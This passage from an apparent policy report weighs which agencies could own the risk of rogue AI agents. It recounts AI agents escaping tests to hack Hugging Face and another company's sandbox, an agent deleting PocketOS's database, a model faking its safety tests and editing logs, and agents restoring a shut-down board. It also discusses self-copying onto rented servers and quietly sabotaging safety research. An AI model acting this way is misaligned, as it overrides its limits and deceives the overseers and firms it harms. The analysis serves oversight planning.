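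The FTC began using this power on AI incidents in the autumn of 2026. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency had sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays the details, which Curi got from a person familiar with the investigation. The agency sent the demands on October 14, and each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On October 26 the agency demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

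The request for marketing materials suggests that a case could rest on deceptive advertising, for example if a company advertises that it monitors its models closely but its records show that agents went unnoticed for weeks. That risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it could also lead them to make fewer.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a talk on September 25 in which FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when companies have claimed a system slipped out of human control, the records have later shown it doing what people told it to do. He wants to use the FTC's existing powers, and suggested that its authority over companies that hide data breaches could extend to AI developers.

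This is a sensible rule for deciding who is liable. A company chose the model, gave it access and decided whether to watch it, so it should not be able to blame its own software. But the rule is less convincing as a description of what happened. OpenAI told its models to solve hacking problems, not to attack Hugging Face. Brinsa, who likes Ferguson's approach, concedes that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules, although it used only access that people had left within its reach.

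The two questions need different investigations. Engineers had to find out why the 737 MAX's flight-control software kept pushing the nose down, even though nobody suggested holding the software legally responsible. An FTC lawyer who assumes that an AI agent did what somebody told it to will look for a bad instruction or a careless permission, which is often the right approach. But the lawyer would find no bad instruction behind the model that fakes its tests, because the problem lies in what the model learned in training.

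Ferguson has also set himself some limits. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls Ferguson's argument that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid. Ferguson also objected to penalising a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. The injury requirement is the bigger obstacle to a misalignment case, because he could drop the objection about misuse without contradicting himself when no customer has done anything wrong.

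In the case of the faked tests, the FTC would have two narrow grounds for acting. It could argue that releasing the model is likely to injure customers, which is easier once the company has set a release date. Or it could show that the company told the public its models were safely tested while knowing that some of the tests had never happened. If the company made no public claims about testing and didn't release the model, the FTC would have no customers to protect.

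### How the missions score as owners

| Element | Police and prosecutors | Export control | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | No: crimes by people and companies | No: dangerous items and hostile recipients | No: deceived or injured customers |
| Powers | Partial: strong, but only once there is an offence | Partial: very fast, but aimed at foreign access | Partial: can sue and impose long settlements |
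| Information | No: depends on a complaint | No: depends on tips and licence applications | Partial: can demand documents and testimony |
| Capacity | Partial: experts on hacking, few on how models learn | Partial: experts on chips and weapons | Partial: some technologists, tight budget |
| Accountability | No | No | No |

The accountability scores follow from the mission scores. Congress could ask the FTC why it failed to stop a misleading advertisement, but it could hardly blame the agency for a model that deceived its own developer.

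The FTC is the best placed of these agencies because it can demand documents without first proving that anyone broke the law. It can also order a company to delete its models, which is an unusually strong remedy. In 2021 it made Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, delete the facial recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order.

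### Stretching the laws that already exist

A good case can be made for relying on these agencies. They already have their powers, while a new regulator would need a vote in Congress and then years of hiring. Ohm told the Senate that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles of liability to new situations, and the Amazon injunction is some evidence for that. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, add that agencies, unlike people who sue, can act on a risk before anyone is injured.

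Liability also puts the burden of understanding a model on its developer, which knows the most about it. An official does not need to understand how a model learned to fake test results if fear of a lawsuit leads the developer to find out. Lawyers are already warning companies about liability. Cohen and colleagues advise companies that want to test a model with reduced safeguards to record the risks, the containment measures and who approved the decision. Companies that followed this advice would be safer, and investigators would have records to examine.

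The usual reply is that such enforcement comes late and adds nothing to the government's expertise. The delay is hard to dispute. The FTC sent its demands 12 weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and any settlement will take much longer. Fear of a lawsuit may also do little to prevent the worst cases, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that destroys it. Wiener calls this problem underdeterrence.

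Facebook's history with the FTC suggests that even a settlement may do little to help the agency foresee harm. In 2011 the company agreed to outside privacy assessments every two years for 20 years. An app then collected data on tens of millions of users, and the data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2017 the assessors reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The FTC fined the company $5 billion in 2019, after journalists exposed what happened.

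The complaint about expertise is slightly overstated. The FTC employs technologists, and it learned much about data security by bringing cases for two decades. But Sharma and Rozenshtein note that the agency struggles to match AI companies' salaries, and learning one case at a time is slow when developers release new models every few months. A prosecutor learns even less, because she only needs to understand one incident well enough to win the case.

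Liability is also weaker when the problem comes from a training method that several companies use. A developer that discovers its model has been faking safety tests has good reason to fix the model, but the risk of being sued gives its lawyers a reason to keep the discovery quiet. When the FAA learns of a dangerous defect in an aircraft, it can order every operator of that type to correct it. No prosecutor, export official or consumer regulator is responsible for telling other AI developers to check their models.

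## Cybersecurity agencies as owners of rogue AI agents

Cybersecurity agencies routinely warn organisations about dangers before those dangers reach them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a list of software flaws that attackers are already using and sets deadlines for civilian federal agencies to fix them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Australian Signals Directorate also issue alerts, and all three respond to attacks at any hour. They can share technical details quickly because their governments, along with those of Canada and New Zealand, have shared intelligence for decades in the Five Eyes alliance. These agencies would be natural owners of rogue AI agents if an agent in a network looks like any other intruder.

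Many people who defend networks think intrusions by rogue AI agents can be handled much like intrusions by people. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (August 2026) collected the views of former officials and security experts. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said an intrusion by an agent is "really not gonna play out all that differently" from one by a person at a keyboard. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents looked for exposed systems, stole credentials and moved from one connected system to the next, as human intruders have done for years. The experts expected agents to be faster and more persistent, and one put the odds of a similar incident at a US federal agency at "seven out of 10". But most thought that familiar defences would still work if organisations used them. Johnson (2026) found similar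 confidence among the experts he consulted for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*.

The existing warning channels also worked in July. OT-ISAC, a centre through which industrial companies share warnings, published the notice *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, without needing a new law or agency. OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

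### What counts as a cyber incident

Security professionals usually define a cyber incident as harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A thief who reads private files breaches their confidentiality. Someone who alters the files damages their integrity, and someone who locks the owner out takes away their availability.

The Australian Government's *Australian Cyber Response Plan* (2025) uses a broad version of this definition. It covers any "unwanted or unexpected" event that could affect one of the three, "regardless of the malicious intent and/or origin". The definition therefore already included non-malicious events when the Medicare case arose, but the Rapid Review found that officials' procedures suited malicious activity. Officials had planned for and practised a narrower range of incidents than the plan covered.

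Under US federal law, an event also counts as an incident if it violates security or acceptable use policies. An employee who mines cryptocurrency on an office computer therefore causes an incident even if no data is harmed.

An agent that breaks into another organisation's systems easily meets both definitions. It breaches confidentiality as soon as it reads something private, and nobody has to establish why it did so.

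An agent that copies itself onto rented servers is harder to classify. To make a full copy, it has to take the model's weights out of the developer's systems, which is a breach of confidentiality because the weights are among the company's most valuable secrets. But once the copy is running on servers it pays for, the hosting company's machines are working normally and nobody's data is exposed. The copy could run for months without causing another incident. If the developer had already published the weights, as many do, the initial copying would not breach confidentiality either.

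When an agent misuses access that somebody properly gave it, whether that counts as a cybersecurity incident depends on what the agent does. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database made the data unavailable, which is clearly an incident. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian directorate's cybersecurity centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with CISA, the NCSC and three other agencies, gives a subtler example. An agent whose job is to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates because they require restarts. That puts the system at risk, so it counts too. A purchasing agent might instead pay a supplier that the firm had decided to drop. If the login is valid, the payment system works and the records are accurate, this would probably fall outside the Australian definition, though it might break a company policy and so meet the American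 one.

A model could quietly corrupt its developer's safety research without causing a cyber incident. If it edits the logs, as the model that faked its safety tests did, it damages the integrity of data. But a more careful model might design weak experiments, or advise its developer to drop the ones most likely to expose it. The files would then accurately record bad research. Officials could stretch "integrity" to cover this, but then careless research by scientists would also count as a cyber incident.

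American officials have noticed this gap. On October 16, 2026, they published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and an AI centre at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It introduces the term "SI control incident", in which SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and these compromise the limits on its task or the measures that keep people in control. It can occur during development or testing, and it doesn't require an outside victim.

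NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by what it affects. The two overlap but are "not coextensive". An agent could cause a control incident by making unauthorised payments or moving machinery. The payment to the dropped supplier would probably count as a control incident if it was large enough, and so would the copy on rented servers. Bad safety research is a less certain case, because an investigator would have to show that the model had got round a limit and had not merely done poor work.

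This closely matches the definition of a rogue agent, and it assigns incidents by cause. It also means CISA has agreed in writing that the usual definition of its work leaves out some incidents.

Private contracts can have a similar gap. Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026) quotes the lawyer Tim Johnson, who points out that many cyber insurance policies define a hacker as a person.

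### Whether models can copy themselves

Most of the evidence on self-copying comes from tests of the separate skills it requires, and the results have improved quickly. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely downloadable models had made working copies of themselves, Meta's in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The copies ran on a computer that the models could already use, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could get out of a developer's network or pay for servers afterwards.

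Britain's AI Security Institute covered more of the process in RepliBench, a set of tests it published in April 2025. The institute concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves, though they could do many of the steps involved. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. Models struggled most with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. In December 2025 the institute reported that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

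Today's models would very likely do better. According to Nextgov/FCW, OpenAI's engineers said that before the Hugging Face attack, their models had built a message board for swapping hacking techniques and restored it after people shut it down. During the attack, the agents also took over another company's code sandbox and worked from there. This is some evidence that models can now persist when people try to stop them, although a message board is much easier to restore than a running copy of a large model. The published accounts of the attack do not describe any model copying its own weights.

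If a model copied itself onto rented servers, the company renting them out would be in the best position to notice. Covino and colleagues propose an exchange through which AI developers and cloud companies would detect and disrupt agents that carry out cyberattacks. They also suggest giving agents that deal with critical infrastructure a permanent identifier that others can verify. An honest operator could use the identifier to help prove which agent is its own. A rogue agent would have good reason to discard its identifier, but a hospital or power company could refuse to deal with an agent that lacks one.

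### What the agencies have said and done

The six agencies' guidance on agents, published on May 1, 2026, shows that they understand misalignment fairly well. They describe agents that find loopholes in their goals, behave differently during tests, or misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. They recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks and planning for unexpected behaviour.

Under the heading "Rogue agents", ASD's ACSC and its partners discuss agents that an attacker has compromised, for instance by stealing their credentials. They also advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks and to decide in their own policies who owns the risk. This is sensible advice for a company that buys an agent, but it divides the risk among users and doesn't make any government agency responsible for all of it.

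The agencies' most prominent warning was entirely about attackers. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a statement that the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed on June 22, predicted that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. It referred to "malicious actors" and "adversaries" but did not mention agents acting on their own. Stephanie Crowe, the head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, was one of the signatories. Three days before she signed it, an OpenAI model had got into the Medicare statistics site, but her agency did not hear about the intrusion until September.

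The NCSC had also assumed that a person would be in charge. In May 2025 it judged that fully automated, advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027, and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face fourteen months later. The NCSC has produced much of its public work on agents, including the May guidance and the June statement, jointly with its partners.

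The October practices were a change because they address agents that misbehave without being told to. The ten voluntary practices cover five stages, from preparation to reporting, and include notifying the government. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit security flaws frequently, to run drills, and to watch for channels through which a model could copy its weights. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls this the government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which companies test models.

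By the end of November, CISA was warning about attackers again. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that CISA had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of a break-in. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The agency's focus on current attacks is understandable, but James Q. Wilson's account of how agencies protect their core task suggests that CISA will keep giving rogue agents lower priority unless somebody makes them part of its job.

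None of the three agencies appears to have a formal assignment to handle rogue agents. Australia comes closest, because its plan makes the signals directorate the lead agency on operational cybersecurity, and that would cover any cyber incident a rogue agent causes. In the United States, recent decisions have pointed away from CISA. In early October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. CISA was absent from the announcement (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later it was still missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

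### Catching the intruder and leaving the model alone

If CISA had been watching in July and had done everything well, it would have helped Hugging Face remove the agents, made sure the company fixed the flaws they used, and warned similar companies. But OpenAI would still have had the same model, trained the same way, and could have run it again the next day.

CISA could not have prevented that. Its binding orders apply to civilian federal agencies, and it has no authority over how a company trains or tests a model. Australia's signals directorate has a stronger power, since ministers can authorise it to intervene in a critical infrastructure company's systems as a last resort during a serious cyberattack. But this power would apply to the company under attack rather than the AI's developer, which would usually be in California.

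The agencies also depend on others to report incidents. In 2022 Congress instructed CISA to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Developers have no matching federal duty, as Covino and colleagues note, and a victim may never learn that the intruder was an AI agent. Johnson lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that say their models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations over the summer. Many of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes. If so, responding to them one victim at a time would be a poor substitute for securing the tests.

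Looking for an attacker can also send an investigation in the wrong direction. Governments try to identify who is behind a cyberattack partly so that they can punish them, and Australia's plan includes "imposing costs" on foreign attackers. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar intruder in a government network will ask which country or gang sent it. If the intruder is a rogue agent, nobody sent it, and the most urgent call is to the developer, who may be able to shut it down.

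### Containing an agent without knowing what it wants

Defenders can reply that they do not need to know why an agent is misbehaving to stop it. Former CISA director Chris Krebs argues in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that organisations should know whether they could notice an AI at work in their systems and stop it quickly. Neither task depends on whether the agent is misaligned, confused or working for a criminal. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, told Nextgov/FCW that instructions can fail, so organisations should use separate controls that prevent an agent from reaching forbidden systems.

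Cybersecurity has a good precedent for dealing with rogue AI agents. Conficker, a self-copying program that began to spread in late 2008, infected millions of computers. Security companies and internet registries worked together to block the web addresses it used to receive orders, long before anyone knew what its makers wanted it for. They prevented most of the harm it could have done, although hundreds of thousands of computers remained infected years later. Most of the organisers came from private companies, so the case is better evidence for the method than for putting government agencies in charge.

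The reply is convincing for an agent that breaks into a network, and fairly convincing for one that misuses its access, since an organisation can limit what any agent deletes or spends. A cybersecurity agency would also avoid the delay that an agency responsible only for misalignment would face while it worked out the cause.

Cybersecurity agencies are less suited to handling a model that corrupts safety research. The model never leaves the systems it is supposed to use, so there is no intruder to remove or unauthorized access to block. Researchers who know what good results would have looked like are best placed to catch the problem.

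Knowing an agent's motive can also help defenders predict where it will go next. A defender who knew that OpenAI's models were looking for test answers could have warned other companies that store them, instead of having to warn everyone. The developer controls containment during training and testing. An agency can publish good advice about containment, as the three American agencies did in October, but somebody needs the authority to check that developers follow it.

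### CISA's lost staff

According to news reports, CISA's workforce fell from about 3,400 to 2,400. The second figure is about right. Gottumukkala (2026), then the agency's acting director, told Congress in February 2026 that it had 2,341 employees. The starting figure is less certain. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025) cites budget documents with 3,732 funded positions, but agencies rarely fill every funded position. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA has lost roughly a third of its staff since the beginning of 2025, which implies a starting workforce of about 3,500, close to the 3,400 in news reports.

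The cuts had little to do with AI. Axios attributes them largely to President Trump's anger at CISA, whose director had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs, but the agency has also announced plans to hire more than 300 people.

Even fewer people were at work for part of February, after a funding dispute shut down the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, on February 14. SecurityWeek's *CISA Navigates DHS Shutdown With Reduced Staff* (2026) reported that only 888 employees, about 38%, were still working. CISA kept maintaining its list of exploited flaws, but an agency with so few staff at work has little time to prepare for a kind of intruder it has not met before.

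The NCSC and the Australian directorate belong to intelligence agencies and did not go through these cuts. But a weak CISA matters to them too, because AI companies are mostly American. If OpenAI had told CISA about the Medicare access in August, CISA could have phoned its Australian partner the same day, provided it had someone responsible for making the call.

### How cybersecurity agencies score as owners

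| Element | Score |
|---|---|
| Mission | Partial: covers rogue agents that harm systems or data, but not misalignment itself |
| Powers | Partial: some over government networks and critical infrastructure, none over training |
| Information | Partial: good contacts with victims and foreign partners, no right to hear from developers about internal incidents |
| Capacity | Partial: expert at finding and removing intruders, less so at explaining how models behave, and much reduced at CISA |
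| Accountability | Partial: answer for a poor response to a break-in, but not for the model that caused it |

These agencies are better candidates than the FTC, mainly because they can act on a rogue agent without finding a broken promise or an injured customer. Congress could improve two of the scores fairly easily by adding control incidents to CISA's legal duties and requiring developers to report them. Developers would then have to tell CISA about the purchasing agent's unauthorised payment, if it was serious enough, and about a model that evaded its developer's controls without touching anyone else's network. CISA would still need the power to make a developer change its tests, and staff who could judge whether the change had worked.

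## Emergency-management agencies as planners for loss of control

Emergency managers try to decide in advance who will lead the response to an emergency. They usually assign this role by hazard, so that one ministry leads after a flood and another during an epidemic. Unlike prosecutors, they can often put off asking who or what is to blame, because people without electricity need help whether a storm, a saboteur or a rogue AI agent cut off the supply. Even if no agency is responsible for misalignment, a government could name someone in advance to lead the response when it causes an emergency.

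Suppose copies of an AI model are running on rented servers in several countries, with no person directing them. They pay for the servers by trading electricity, and their trades leave part of Australia short of power. (Human traders helped cause blackouts in California in 2000 and 2001.) Somebody has to take charge, even though the copies have not broken into anyone's computers and the electricity market's software is working normally.

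### Australia's table of hazards

Australia's arrangements are in PM&C's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2025), a policy document that the prime minister's department reviews every year. Its main tool is a table that gives each hazard a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official. These are six of its 14 rows:

| Hazard | Lead minister | Coordinating agency |
|---|---|---|
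| Cyber incidents | Cyber Security | Department of Home Affairs |
| Energy supply crises | Energy | Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water |
| Public health crises | Health | Department of Health and Aged Care |
| Radiological and nuclear incidents | Health | Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency |
| Space weather | Emergency Management | National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) |
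| Novel or ambiguous hazards | Emergency Management, by default | NEMA, by default |

The coordinating agency has to write a national plan for its hazard, train staff and hold exercises. During a crisis it shares information, settles priorities and stops departments from working against each other. The role brings no new legal powers, and ministers and officials keep the ones they have. According to ANAO, the national auditor, the government used the framework between 2020 and 2023 for Covid, floods, cyclones and several cyber incidents, including a data breach at the health insurer Medibank.

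The table assigns some crises by cause and others by consequence. An attack counts as terrorism because of the attacker's intention, but a power shortage is an energy crisis whatever caused it. The radiological row covers accidents, malicious acts and "any other unexpected event". The list of natural disasters includes meteorite strikes, so Australia has already decided who would coordinate the response to one.

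If a hazard is missing from the table, PM&C chooses a coordinator together with NEMA and other agencies, based on "where the impacts and consequences of the hazard primarily fall". NEMA is in charge until they agree, so no emergency in Australia should go without a coordinator for long.

In the electricity example, the energy department would be the easy choice to lead the response. It would restore power, but it would have no particular reason to find out which company made the model, and copies of it could keep trading. If the copies next caused damage in hospitals, the health department could take over as coordinator, even though the cause was the same.

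PM&C can avoid this by asking NEMA to coordinate. NEMA does so anyway in the most extreme crises, with the prime minister as lead minister. A catastrophic loss of control would therefore have a coordinator from the start, but the smaller incidents before it could be spread across several departments, at a stage when the model might be easier to stop.

### Whether AI needs its own row

Some months before the Medicare access became public, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argued in The Strategist that AI incidents fall between these hazards. They were responding to the National AI Plan of December 2025, in which the government said it would handle AI incidents through the existing framework. Their article, also available on Open Forum as *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, calls for AI to have its own row and plan.

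The plan Grundy and Sadler describe mostly covers decisions that would be hard to make in a hurry. Officials would agree beforehand who can authorise restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or asking a data centre to cut off computing power. They would also identify what else each of these steps would disrupt. Developers and data centre operators would meet the emergency managers before an emergency. Grundy and Sadler add that Australia's rules on critical infrastructure do not treat the computers that run advanced AI as a distinct source of risk.

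They overlook the row for novel hazards, but that row only partly addresses their point. It has no national plan attached, and it is meant for hazards that nobody anticipated and no existing plan can handle. An official with a cyber plan that nearly fits will probably use it. A government review has also predicted more incidents like the Medicare one, so officials can hardly call them unanticipated.

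The Medicare case supports their argument less than it appears to. The table already named the National Cyber Security Coordinator as the lead official for cyber crises, but the coordinator did not hear about the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email. Adding a better row that named a different official would have made no difference unless somebody had told that official about the incident. The incident may not have qualified as a crisis anyway, because PM&C reserves the word for events that need an immediate response outside business as usual.

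The framework has changed little since then; its latest listed version, from September 2025, made only minor administrative updates. But EconoTimes reports that the agencies the Rapid Review asked to rethink their crisis plans are due to propose changes by the end of 2026. If they do this well, the energy department will have considered AI systems that trade electricity. But the agencies could also produce a dozen careful descriptions of the damage without planning how to deal with the model that caused it.

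Australia's planned AI safety regulator might take on that job. The government also intends to make AI companies report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). A duty limited to hacks would miss the copies that trade electricity, because they would not have hacked anybody.

### Britain's lead departments

Britain similarly assigns each kind of emergency to a lead government department. The Home Office leads after a terrorist attack, and the health department in an epidemic. If the right department is unclear, the Cabinet Office is supposed to decide. The lead department has to plan as well as respond, but it mostly plans for what is in the government's risk assessments.

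Those assessments include advanced AI, but in a form that gives planners little to rehearse. The 2023 edition of the public National Risk Register listed it as a "chronic risk" and gave more disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness as examples. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate document. The department responsible for AI was the obvious candidate to lead in an AI emergency, but Andy Burnham abolished it in 2026.

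Adding loss of control to the register and naming a lead department would help with moderate emergencies, but Britain's experience of Covid suggests that this may not be enough for the largest ones. The health department led on pandemics, but its plan was for influenza, and it had no expertise in closing schools or supporting millions of people who could not work. In July 2024 Heather Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, recommended abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society and having the Cabinet Office prepare for them instead. The government kept lead departments but promised the Cabinet Office a larger role.

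A loss of control that disrupted power, banking and hospitals together would be an emergency of this kind. A department for AI might understand the model better than anyone else in government and still be the wrong body to run the country's response.

### An American law on global catastrophes

The US Congress has gone some way towards giving an emergency agency responsibility for loss of control. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess risks that could set back civilisation around the world. The Act covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and abrupt climate change. It also covers threats from emerging technologies, whether or not anyone intends harm. FEMA must then add a strategy for protecting civilians to the government's emergency plans and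 test it in an exercise.

RAND published the assessment, which covered AI as one of six hazards, in October 2024. Its researchers warned that AI could worsen other catastrophes, including pandemics and nuclear war, and destabilise governments and economies. They also considered the possibility that people would lose power to AI systems. They had much less evidence to work with than they did for asteroids, which have left craters that geologists can count and date.

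It is unclear whether FEMA ever wrote the strategy or held the exercise. The agency has had more immediate problems since January 2025, when President Trump talked about abolishing it. In May, the administration dismissed its acting head, Cameron Hamilton, the day after he told Congress that the agency should continue to exist. The Act requires a new assessment only every ten years. The first predates the break-ins and deleted databases of 2025 and 2026, so it is already out of date on AI, the fastest-changing hazard.

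The Act gives FEMA a reason to think about loss of control, but no right to information from the companies where it might start. California's Office of Emergency Services, by contrast, usually deals with wildfires and earthquakes but receives incident reports under SB 53. The largest developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Very few public bodies have a right to any information about internal deployment. But the developers write these summaries themselves, and the office's staff have to judge whether to believe them.

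### What specialists want governments to prepare

Nobody has much experience responding to a model that has escaped its developer, so the main proposals for emergency planning deal largely with how officials would recognise the emergency and when they should act.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment. Detection relies on pre-release tests and monitoring by developers, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently during testing. Once someone notices a problem, there is no clear threshold for treating it as an emergency. Containment may fail if the system has gained control of significant resources before anyone finds out. Ordinary cybersecurity tools, such as firewalls, are essential but may not be enough.

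Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree with developers on a definition of loss of control, track large computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider making incident reports mandatory. They recommend that developers write and practise escalation procedures. For containment, developers should prepare fast and flexible ways to stop a model, while governments should strengthen the security of model weights and encourage good safety practices. This division seems realistic, since only the developer is likely to know how to stop its model, but it leaves an emergency manager with little to do at the most important moment except make sure that the developer is stopping the model.

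Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) examine the missing threshold in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They held four closed discussions with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts between April and October 2025. They also interviewed researchers and engineers, and ran two exercises in which participants worked through an imagined crisis. The exercises showed them that policymakers knew little about what loss of control could involve.

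They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts list in advance the things they would expect to see beforehand, such as troops moving towards a border, and then watch for them. For AI, the list has seven items:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- gradual drift away from intended behaviour

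Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven have already occurred somewhere, in experiments or in ordinary use.

The warning level, from 0 to 5, then depends on what they have seen. At level 1, the behaviour has appeared only in research or controlled tests. Isolated incidents in ordinary use raise the level to 2, and a consistent pattern across different uses raises it to 3. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several indicators in a single case, strategic concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways remain to contain large-scale harm.

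The incidents of 2026 are hard to place on this scale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which suggests level 1, but Hugging Face is a real company that had nothing to do with the test. The deletion of PocketOS's database was a single incident in ordinary use, which suggests level 2, but it did measurable harm, which is listed under level 4. Two careful officials could rate the same incident two or three levels apart.

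The asteroid network avoids this problem because its thresholds are numbers. Loss of control has no such number yet, but some triggers could be nearly as clear. For example, officials could require an immediate call whenever a model has run outside its developer's control for more than an hour, or has copied its weights to a computer that the developer cannot shut down. They would also have to decide what happens after the call. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave specific countermeasures to later publications.

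Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research put more weight on what people can do before an emergency. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have or could get enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They therefore think the danger would remain even if researchers solved alignment, and that the best available policy is to indefinitely prevent the trigger from causing a loss of control.

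To do that, they would apply their limits on deployment, resources and permissions especially carefully where the stakes are highest, such as in critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research itself. They also want broad emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect. Their view of triggers suits emergency managers well, because a plan that works for both misalignment and malfunction can start before anyone knows which one caused the problem.

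An emergency-management agency's plan would be most useful for *bounded* loss of control, the middle of the three degrees of loss of control. A company and its regulator can usually deal with a deviation, and no agency could respond to extinction.

### Good at coordination, weaker before the emergency

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, FEMA's director, Michael Brown, resigned amid criticism of the slow response. Much of the water had come in because floodwalls built by another agency, the Army Corps of Engineers, failed. Emergency managers have no say over such walls, however well they do their own job.

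In Australia, PM&C has made this limit official policy by excluding prevention and risk reduction from the crisis framework. The framework also excludes financial and economic crises, so it would not apply if the copies in the example had crashed the stock market. Elsewhere, emergency agencies do some prevention, but mainly by reducing the damage a disaster does. FEMA, for instance, pays to raise houses above flood level. The equivalent for AI would be making sure that hospitals keep backups and that power companies can run the grid by hand. Those precautions are useful against many dangers, but they don't make a model less likely to misbehave.

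Some governments have emergency powers that could reach further. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, ministers can make temporary regulations in a severe emergency, though they did not use that power even during Covid. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience considers ministers' powers inadequate for an AI emergency. Such powers also belong to ministers, not to the agencies that coordinate for them.

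| Element | Score |
|---|---|
| Mission | Partial: leads the response to almost any crisis, whatever its cause, but does not prevent misalignment |
| Powers | No: coordinates other agencies but cannot give orders to a developer |
| Information | Partial: hears quickly from other agencies, but from developers only under a law like California's |
| Capacity | Partial: has crisis rooms, trained staff and regular exercises, but few people who can judge a model |
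| Accountability | Partial: answers for a slow or chaotic response, but not for the failure that made it necessary |

Cybersecurity agencies are better placed than emergency managers to catch a rogue AI agent inside a network. Emergency managers become more useful as the damage spreads beyond computers, and they are less likely to waste time looking for an attacker.

Australia could strengthen its arrangements without passing a law. At the next annual review of the framework, PM&C could add a row for loss of control, name an official and require a plan. On the evening of the blackout, that official would know which developer and which server companies to call. If the developer said it had shut down every copy, she would need somebody who could check.

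## Government AI safety and security institutes

AI institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced AI. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Australia has its AI Safety Institute. An official who needed to know whether a developer had shut down every copy of its model would probably call one of them. These institutes might seem to own the risk of misalignment already, because they employ the people in government who know most about it.

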